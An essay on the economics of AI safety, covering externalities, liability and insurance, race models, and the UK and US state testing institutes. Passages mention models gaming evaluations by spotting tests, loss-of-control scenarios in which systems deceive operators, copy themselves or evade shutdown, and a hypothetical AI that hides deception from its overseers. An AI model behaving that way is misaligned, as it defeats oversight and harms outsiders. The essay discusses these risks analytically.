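# Market failures in AI safety and the role of state testing institutes

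## The argument for state testing and the terms it uses

A state testing institute is a publicly funded body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions). The British and American institutes date from November 2023, and at least seven other countries have since formed similar bodies. The usual argument for them is economic. The companies that build the most capable AI systems would bear only part of the harm those systems could do, so they have too little reason to prevent it, and outsiders struggle to tell how much danger remains. People who agree that these problems exist still disagree about whether a government laboratory is the right way to address them.

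### Frontier models and the risks at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long chains of tasks on a computer. The company that trains the model is called the developer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. The boundary of the frontier is imprecise and moves every few months. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from what was then the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), notes that people dispute the term and describes the frontier as "the cutting edge".

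The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers a wide range of harms, from fraud to lost jobs. The case for state testing relies mostly on three of them, in which one model could do great damage to people who never used it.

One is cyberattack, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in as well as help a defender patch them. In spring 2026 the UK institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. That November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, although the authorities had not yet identified who was behind it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's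 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Biological and chemical misuse refers to the concern that a model could give a novice weapon-making guidance that once had to come from an expert. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out, which is a much weaker result than finding that the models could provide such guidance.

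Loss of control is the least certain of the three. It covers systems that deceive their operators, copy themselves or work around attempts to stop them. The UK institute wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

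Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. Testing is appealing partly because it produces evidence before anyone has settled the rules.

### The economic terms

A market failure occurs when free exchange leaves people worse off than an available alternative would. One common cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. The economist Harold Demsetz, writing about property rights, gave the example of overhunting. When nobody controls who hunts, each successful hunt leaves less game for the next hunter, and the first hunter has no reason to consider that loss. Similarly, if a developer sells access to a model and the customer uses it to shut down a hospital, the hospital suffers harm from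 a sale it had no part in.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal, usually the seller, knows more about quality or danger than the other. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the provider cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. A published method for detecting a dangerous ability fits this definition because every developer and government can use it for free, and whoever paid for the research gets only a small share of the benefit. A confidential test report fits it less well. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so only some of its work is a public good.

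A risk is underpriced when its expected cost to society exceeds the cost to those who create it. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing £50 billion of damage to outsiders, and that the developer could pay at most £5 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is £50 million, but the developer's expected cost is at most £5 million, even if every court finds against it.

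Now suppose a test shows that the chance is really one in a hundred. The expected damage rises to £500 million and the developer's expected bill to £50 million. The developer has more reason to take care, but it still expects to pay only a tenth of the cost. The test supplies missing information but does not make the developer pay for harm to outsiders. For that to happen, someone with leverage over the developer, such as a large customer, an insurer, a court or a minister, has to act on the result.

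### The argument in five premises

The argument for a state testing institute goes like this:

1. Much of the possible harm from frontier models falls on outsiders, who neither make the models nor buy them.
2. Liability, insurance and competition do not make developers bear that harm.
3. Buyers and governments cannot see how safe a model is, and too little money goes into finding out.
4. A public body can supply that knowledge better than private testers alone.
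5. The state's own failures do not cancel the gain.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that the risk is underpriced, and either could be false without the other being false. If the harm fell only on customers, they could demand a warranty or a lower price. If courts could make developers pay in full for the harm they cause, developers would want to know about dangers before release and would pay for the testing themselves. Someone who rejects either premise can still favour a testing institute, but only on the narrower ground that buyers and governments lack information.

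Premise 3 contains two complaints that call for different remedies. The first is that developers don't disclose everything they know. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the UK institute's letter made this complaint, saying that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to that limit, and that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. The second is that even developers don't know some things about their models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish evaluations from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so a developer's own staff could miss a dangerous ability. A disclosure law would bring out what developers are hiding, but it would do little about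 what they have never discovered, because somebody must first pay to discover it.

In 2023, DSIT gave several reasons for premise 4. Developers' own tests followed no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and a government tester would be free of commercial pressure. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, has said more bluntly that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". These are good reasons for independent testing, but they would also support testing by an independent private laboratory. DSIT's remaining reason is more specific to the state, because tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, which in DSIT's view only governments can use. The US centre's agreements with developers also allow for testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements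 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Premise 4 therefore seems strongest for biological, chemical and some cyber risks, and more open to dispute for other risks.

Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that the state should test. Whether a bad result should block a release is a separate question that needs an argument about legal power.

### Why the fifth premise is needed

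The argument cannot stop at premise 4. Even if the market underprovides safety knowledge and a public body could provide it, it does not follow that the state should create one. Economists had a well-known disagreement over this step in the 1960s, when they debated funding for scientific research. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other agency not governed by profit and loss, to finance research.

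Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that examining the market alone cannot show whether government would do better. He called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach" because it compares an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one. He thought the comparison should be between arrangements that could actually exist. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), a sympathetic account, discusses the three fallacies he believed the nirvana approach invites.

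- "The grass is always greener": assuming that the government will solve the problem without looking at how. Demsetz granted that Arrow had discussed some difficulties with government provision near the end of the paper, but complained that they never changed the verdict on the market.
- "The free lunch": treating whatever the market leaves undone as waste. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up costs more than it is worth, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.
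- "The people could be different": blaming markets for traits that people carry into any institution. Officials dislike risk as well. Demsetz's example was the postal service, where he thought politicians held back promising improvements for fear of what layoffs would cost them at the polls.

All of this applies to AI. A government that finds too little testing may assume that its own testers will be quick, skilled and impartial. A long list of untested dangers proves little until someone has worked out how much staff, computing power and delay more testing would involve. And a civil servant with an awkward result may worry about a minister's reaction, much as a company's tester worries about a manager's.

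The free-lunch charge is weaker here than it was against Arrow. Demsetz was partly discussing missing insurance, where the person who goes without cover is the one who would have paid for it, so it is fair to suspect that the cover was not worth its price. The victims of an AI-assisted attack never had an offer to turn down. The absence of a bargain between them and the developer shows that bargaining among millions of strangers is expensive, not that the harm is smaller than the cost of preventing it. Demsetz could have replied that a testing institute is not free either, since it is a government bureau and Demsetz (1964) had already counted "markets, government bureaus, and policing devices" among scarce goods.

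The Fraser Institute itself stresses that Demsetz did not think free markets were always preferable; he wanted the alternatives compared. For AI testing, that means comparing state institutes, given their actual speed, independence and methods, with what developers and private testers would do without them.

### The institutes, and how they differ from regulators and standards bodies

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of April 2023 and opened as the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, on 2 November 2023 (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In February 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. It moved to the Cabinet Office when Burnham abolished its parent department in July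 2026 (Raconteur, *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023) and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order gives the new term the same meaning US law already gave the old one (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). By 12 October the centre had its present name, the Center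 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, Australia's in 2026.

The UK institute is not a regulator, which can forbid something or fine someone for doing it. Britain has several regulators whose work touches AI, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority. DSIT wrote at the outset that the institute would not certify any system as safe, that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The US centre also works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

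A standards body writes down agreed ways of making or measuring things, which others can adopt. NIST, for example, dates from 1901, keeps America's official time and gets much of the credit for the country's data encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). A standard might specify how to test any model for help with cyberattacks, whereas a testing institute runs that test on a particular model and reports the result. The two jobs overlap in practice. The US centre sits inside NIST and helps industry write voluntary standards, and the UK institute told Burnham that it would soon publish draft standards on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research and managing risk.

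Because it lacks legal power, a testing institute can address only some of the five premises. It can reduce the ignorance described in premise 3. When the UK institute's staff break through a model's safeguards, they send the results to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. If the company chose not to fix the fault, the institute could not fine the company or stop the release, and the same people as before would bear any resulting harm.

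## Harm to outsiders and the limits of liability and insurance

Unlike a testing institute, a court can make a developer pay for the harm its model causes, which gives a developer that expects to lose in court a reason to be careful beforehand. According to premises 1 and 2, outsiders would still bear much of the harm from frontier AI. That is doubtful for everyday harms but seems right for very large ones, mostly because the damages could exceed what a company can pay.

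### Who gets hurt

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the distinction is standard in the economics of accidents. If an AI coding agent puts a bug into a customer's core systems, the customer can bargain with the supplier over the risk or switch to another. But if a model that is still in testing copies itself onto other people's servers and commits cybercrimes, the victims have no dealings with the developer. Most of the cyber, biological and loss-of-control scenarios used to argue for state testing resemble the second example.

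Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the costs of some past disasters for scale. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10bn worldwide, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost tens of billions, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16tn.

The owners of an AI developer could well come through a $50bn cyberattack or a regional epidemic unharmed, even if their model caused it. Human extinction is different because it would kill the developer's staff and shareholders too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it. A developer that pressed on anyway would probably be wrong about the danger, and showing it the evidence would do more good than threatening to sue. This strengthens the case for testing. But even with extinction, someone who stands to make a fortune may accept a risk that nearly everyone else would refuse.

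### How much care is efficient

Suppose a developer spends x on precautions, and an accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society's total expected cost is

x + p(x)h

Society's total expected cost is x + p(x)h, where x is spending on precaution, p(x) is the probability of harm given that spending, and h is the harm in dollars. This total is lowest when the last dollar of precaution reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, which economists call the efficient level of care. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, whether or not they were careless. The developer's own expected cost is then also x + p(x)h, so even a selfish developer chooses the efficient level.

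That only works if the developer can pay h. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay in full what a court finds they owe. If an injurer's assets w are smaller than h, the most it can lose is w, so it minimises x + p(x)w instead and spends too little.

Suppose a precaution costs $1bn and cuts the chance of a $5tn disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Expected harm falls by $2.5bn, so society is $1.5bn better off after paying for the precaution. But a developer worth $800bn can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss falls by only $0.4bn and it declines to take the precaution. It would have to be worth at least $2tn for the precaution to pay for itself. Testing would not change the decision, because the developer in this example already knows the odds.

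Most accident law uses negligence instead of strict liability, so an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a test proposed by the American judge Learned Hand, a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the injury times its size (B < P × L). Here the precaution costs $1bn and prevents $2.5bn of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. A developer that takes it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, and so avoids an expected loss of $0.8bn. That is still less than the $1bn cost, so the developer would still skip the precaution, but a developer worth $1tn would now take it.

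So negligence can give a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, provided that courts can reliably tell who was careful. But outsiders still bear all of the remaining 0.05% risk, worth another $2.5bn in expected harm. This remaining risk is Weil's concern about the Hand formula in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*.

Limited assets also make care slightly cheaper for a firm, because money spent on care can no longer go to victims if the firm goes bankrupt. Trout credits this complication in the theory to the economist Randolph Beard. The effect hardly matters when risks are this small. In the example it is worth 0.05% of $1bn, or $500,000.

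### What developers could actually pay

Trout cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem from studies of environmental damage. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies, also found that compulsory insurance can help. But Trout does not think the judgment-proof problem is the main one in frontier AI, a conclusion he says surprised him.

Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden bill for $20bn. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many start-ups could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were less certain, because they had little cash to spare but might have raised more if investors didn't panic. These valuations date from the first half of 2025, and those of AI start-ups change quickly. Trout also asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies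 had to keep $20bn in cash at all times in case of an accident. He guessed not, and suspected that the race for market share mattered more to them.

The argument depends heavily on the $20bn figure, which Trout chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. That makes it the right figure for judging whether insurance would help, but it is far too small for the disasters that worry supporters of state testing. A company worth $3tn could pay less than a fifth of a loss the size of the pandemic's cost to the United States. It would probably pay much less, since a large part of a technology company's value is expected future profit, and such a disaster would wipe out much of that. Every developer is therefore judgment-proof for a pandemic, including the large ones that could pay for the damage from a bad cyberattack.

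### Bills that never arrive

Even a developer that could pay damages may never have to. To win a negligence case, the victim has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, declining to build the system doesn't count as one. Identifying such a step is likely to be extremely hard with systems that their own makers don't fully understand, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main law review article on the subject.

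Harm from AI can also be hard to trace. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that if a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines Meta publishing a model from which Chinese laboratories learn enough to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. A court could not plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm, because the chain of cause and effect is too long. Still, Weil thinks that AI harms will usually be easier to trace than, say, the damage from one company's carbon emissions, and that seems right for accidents involving a single known system.

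A large enough catastrophe could also leave no working court to sue in. In a smaller disaster, the government might help, and a company that expects the state to absorb part of the loss may take less care. Trout calls this "charity hazard". Besides a bailout, the help could include emergency services to contain the damage, taxpayer compensation for victims, or favourable loans and contracts for a company the government considers vital to national security. It is uncertain how much this matters. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the government gave the responsible companies little charity, although they relied on its emergency response. A developer that expects public fury and harsh new rules after a disaster also has little reason to expect a rescue.

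### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil, a law professor, accepts most of this but thinks the law can be repaired. He wants strict liability for harms from advanced AI, so that victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if someone blasting dynamite nearby hits you with rubble, they owe you compensation however careful they were. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods. A negligence rule only requires them to follow established ones, and nobody has yet established methods for making very capable systems safe.

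Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for harms too large for a developer to cover. They would apply when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected harm from that risk is $2bn, so each participant receives a further $20m. The developer thus pays for the catastrophe in advance, while it still has the money and a court can still enforce payment.

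Weil's scheme depends on near misses happening. The $2bn award matches the expected harm only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20bn for the developer to face the full expected cost, and a start-up might again be unable to pay. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warning shots, and that it might lead them to eliminate the small, embarrassing failures without doing much about the large ones. In response, he proposes making the punitive award depend on whether the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the big risk.

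Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, judges dislike awards that are many times the compensation (here 200 times), and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil therefore expects that legislators would have to change the law. Legislation would also let developers know the rules before the first case.

A jury would also need to put a number on a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury would at least have evidence from one real failure. He has encouraged safety researchers to develop better estimates. A state institute's tests could help a court decide how much a developer should pay.

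Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung share Weil's worry about catastrophe, but they fear that strict liability would hold back innovation, and they note that AI also brings outsiders benefits for which developers aren't paid. Weil answers that governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of exempting developers from liability for harm, which makes sense if the subsidies exist and are well aimed. Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance or other cover, so a large expansion of liability would insure the same injuries twice, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. This objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for a catastrophe that almost nobody has insured against.

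### Compulsory insurance

If a developer can't pay for a disaster, the government could require it to buy insurance. The premium would turn the remote risk of a disaster into a yearly cost, which the developer could lower by being careful. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) showed that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care their customers take. When they can't, it weakens incentives through moral hazard, because the customer has handed over the risk and pays the same premium however careful it is.

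Trout's framework builds on the same idea. It first looks for reasons why a firm takes too little care without insurance, and then for signs that insurers could do enough inspecting, pricing and research to outweigh the moral hazard. He thinks a broad mandate with low limits would be close to useless for frontier AI. Insurers would exclude the catastrophic risks, and the biggest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives. His preferred version has these features:

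- It covers only a few developers at the frontier, and only named catastrophic risks.
- Each developer must carry about $2bn of cover or more.
- Insurers may not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- Captives do not count, and the insurer needs a high rating for financial strength.

Trout doesn't expect the ordinary market to offer such policies. Insurers told him that even a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost roughly 6–10% of the limit each year, and he thinks insurers would probably stop offering cover well before $2bn. So he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, under threat that the government will otherwise make insurance companies create a joint pool. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. He says the company did not fund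 the research, which he finished before joining.

If an insurer in the invented example covered the developer for $2bn, a small fraction of the $5tn at stake, the precaution would halve a 0.1% chance of paying out and so save the insurer $1m in expected claims. The insurer would not offer a discount large enough to pay for a $1bn precaution, or have much reason to insist on one, because its loss stops at the policy limit, just as the developer's stops at bankruptcy. Trout would answer that the same precautions can prevent disasters of different sizes. A mutual that wants to avoid $2bn accidents, which are presumably more common, will demand better security and monitoring, and these should also make larger disasters less likely. This is plausible for stolen models and runaway agents, but less obvious for a model that does nothing alarming until it helps someone make a biological weapon.

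Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would manage even the smaller task, citing more than two decades of cyber insurance. Companies hid most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Attackers kept changing their methods, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged a customer's defences mostly by questionnaire and set its premium mostly by its revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saw little change in its premium. Some insurers' lawyers preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place when an attack succeeded, in case the information came out in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because there is so little agreement about which safeguards work.

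Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. He adds that a premium based only on size still discourages a developer from deploying too much too fast, even if it doesn't reward care. His best example is nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s had very little data but estimated one serious incident in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be about right. The latest government report at the time put it at one in 20,000 years.

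The nuclear case is encouraging, but frontier models change every few months, while a power station stays much the same for decades and can be inspected in person. Operators' liability insurance also didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. For now, Schwarcz and Wolff seem to be right about pricing, because insurers can't yet observe how much care a frontier developer takes, as Shavell's result requires. Both sides want developers to disclose more, which would help insurers judge this.

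### The law and the insurance market in late 2026

Legislators have taken up few of these repairs. California's S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. It limits penalties to $1m for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. In the latter case, the fine would be less than 0.1% of the damage. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but they face the same problems of proof. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, that put more weight on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the shift towards reporting because incident reports would give insurers and governments data they lack.

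A US House Democrat published a draft bill in autumn 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The European Commission, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims of AI claim compensation, and the European Parliament chose not to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

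Insurers have become more wary of AI. Trout reported in 2025 that existing policies would probably pay for most AI losses seen so far, such as copyright claims and false statements by chatbots, although few policies mentioned AI. But AI exclusions were becoming more common, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing new ones for generative AI. Catastrophes already had very little cover, because nearly all policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. By January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much insurance as they wanted, even for lawsuits over much smaller harms. Several start-ups have begun to sell AI insurance, but as of 2025 it covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers.

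### Why developers take care anyway

Developers spend money on safety even though the law is this weak, and often without any legal duty to do so. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and they describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary.

This is partly because safety is often a form of product quality. Customers dislike a chatbot that invents company policies, so the developer that fixes this wins business. Tsoy (2026) models this mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. The firms then bargain with it over fees, decide whether to do more safety training of their own, and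 finally compete for customers. Accidents, such as wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. This gives each firm a reason to spend on safety, even though much of its gain is a loss to others in the industry. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work makes all the firms more profitable but it recovers only part of that value in fees. Minimum safety standards raise spending in the model, although very strict ones cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

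This result is a good reason not to assume that every AI harm is underpriced, but it is purely theoretical and excludes catastrophic risks by design. In Tsoy's model, firms bear the consequences of the accidents they cause, whereas premise 1 is about harm they don't bear. An industry can also spend more on safety than would maximise its profit and still spend less than the public needs. Frontier developers are the upstream provider, so the less reassuring part of the result applies most directly to them.

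Reputation and fear of regulation might deter harms that liability does not, since neither requires a victim to win in court. After Three Mile Island, for example, American nuclear operators realised that an accident at any plant would damage them all. They set up a body to inspect one another's plants and later tied its findings to their insurance premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, though he stresses that government regulators backed it. But the operators organised only after a major accident, even though the law had made them share the cost of any such accident in the country since 1975. Before the accident, their shared reputation had let each operator rely on the others' caution.

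For the largest disasters, reputation and regulation have the same limit as liability. Angry customers and legislators can destroy a company, but they can't take more than it is worth. The $800bn developer in the example gains $0.4bn from the precaution whether the threat comes from a court, a boycott or a ban. It would take the precaution only if something else made up the $0.6bn shortfall before any disaster. Customers might do so if they could see the precaution and preferred to buy from a careful company. Managers might also take the precaution out of conscience, since they care about more than money.

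In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model and so gave up revenue. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to have been the main reason, because developers are hard to sue. Concern for its reputation and fear of regulation are more plausible motives. If criminals had used a newly released model in a major attack, news reports would have named its maker, and legislators would have had a stronger argument for strict rules. But the founders' own concern about AI risk would explain the decision equally well, as would a calculation that a reputation for restraint appeals to large customers.

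A single decision is not enough to distinguish these motives, but a pattern of decisions might be. If developers respond mainly to reputation and regulation, we should expect them to hold back when the harm would be sudden, visible and easy to trace to them, and to take less care over harm that is slow or hard to trace. A developer moved by concern for outsiders would be careful about both. The restriction does show that a developer will sometimes give up revenue to avoid harming people who are not its customers. It doesn't show whether Anthropic gave up as much as the efficient rule would require, because outsiders can measure neither the revenue it lost nor the harm it prevented. Such restraint also becomes more expensive once a rival has a similar model to sell.

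## How competition between developers lowers spending on safety

A developer that delays a release to run more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Competition therefore gives developers a second reason to spend too little on safety, besides their inability to pay for harm to outsiders. It discourages spending even on preventing disasters that would ruin the developer itself, because precautions take time and the first developer to finish may win most of the market.

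Nearly all the work on this question is mathematical modeling. The models show what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but they are not evidence of how real companies behave.

### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

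Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = µ/(en)

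and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). (If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution.) With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity makes two teams perfectly safe, but five still face a 60% chance.

No outsiders appear in this model. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, and the teams gamble anyway.

If the two teams in the example can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival drops its precautions to stay in front. This is a concern for testing institutes, which exist partly to find out how capable the leading AI systems are. But the teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Openness looks much better in later models that drop this assumption.

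### The incentive in a payoff table

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by taking less care. All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

In an invented example of this incentive, two developers compete for a market worth $100bn. If both are careful or both rush, they split it evenly. If only one rushes, it takes $80bn and the other gets $20bn. Each firm that rushes adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would leave both with nothing. The table gives expected payoffs in billions of dollars, with the firm's own payoff first and its rival's second.

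| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| Firm rushes | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

In the table, 72 is the expected value, in billions of dollars, of a 90% chance of $80bn, and 40 is the expected value of an 80% chance of $50bn. Rushing earns a firm an expected $22bn more whatever its rival does, so both firms rush, and each expects $40bn instead of the $50bn it would expect if neither rushed. If the disaster would also cost outsiders $5tn, the 20% chance of it when both firms rush means $1tn of expected harm, which the table does not include.

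Now suppose a test shows that each rushed model actually adds 30 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A firm whose rival is careful still expects $56bn from rushing, compared with $50bn from being careful. If its rival rushes, it expects $20bn from rushing and $14bn from being careful. Both firms therefore keep rushing, although each expects less than half of what it would get if both were careful. The test would stop this race only if it showed that each rushed model added more than 37.5 points, because only then would being careful be the better choice. At the original odds, a charge of more than $22bn for rushing would also stop it.

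Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. In the table, the gain from cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation. If the firm that rushed won only $55bn of the market, both firms would do better to be careful.

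Being first in AI may not be worth so much. Askell and colleagues concede that a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that a race to the bottom is less likely if the first-mover advantage is weak. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may even wait too long to deploy, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. It also finds that premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

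Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of their failures. If so, competition alone doesn't explain a race to the bottom in AI. Weak liability also matters, because it leaves little to offset the reward for being first.

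### More firms and bigger catastrophes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

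In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why, above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out will still suffer the catastrophe if a rival causes it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This reasoning depends on how much safer the world becomes when one firm leaves, so a firm that was causing most of the danger would have a good reason to stop.

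In the same model, restricting computing power can make AGI less safe. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical size they can also make it safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

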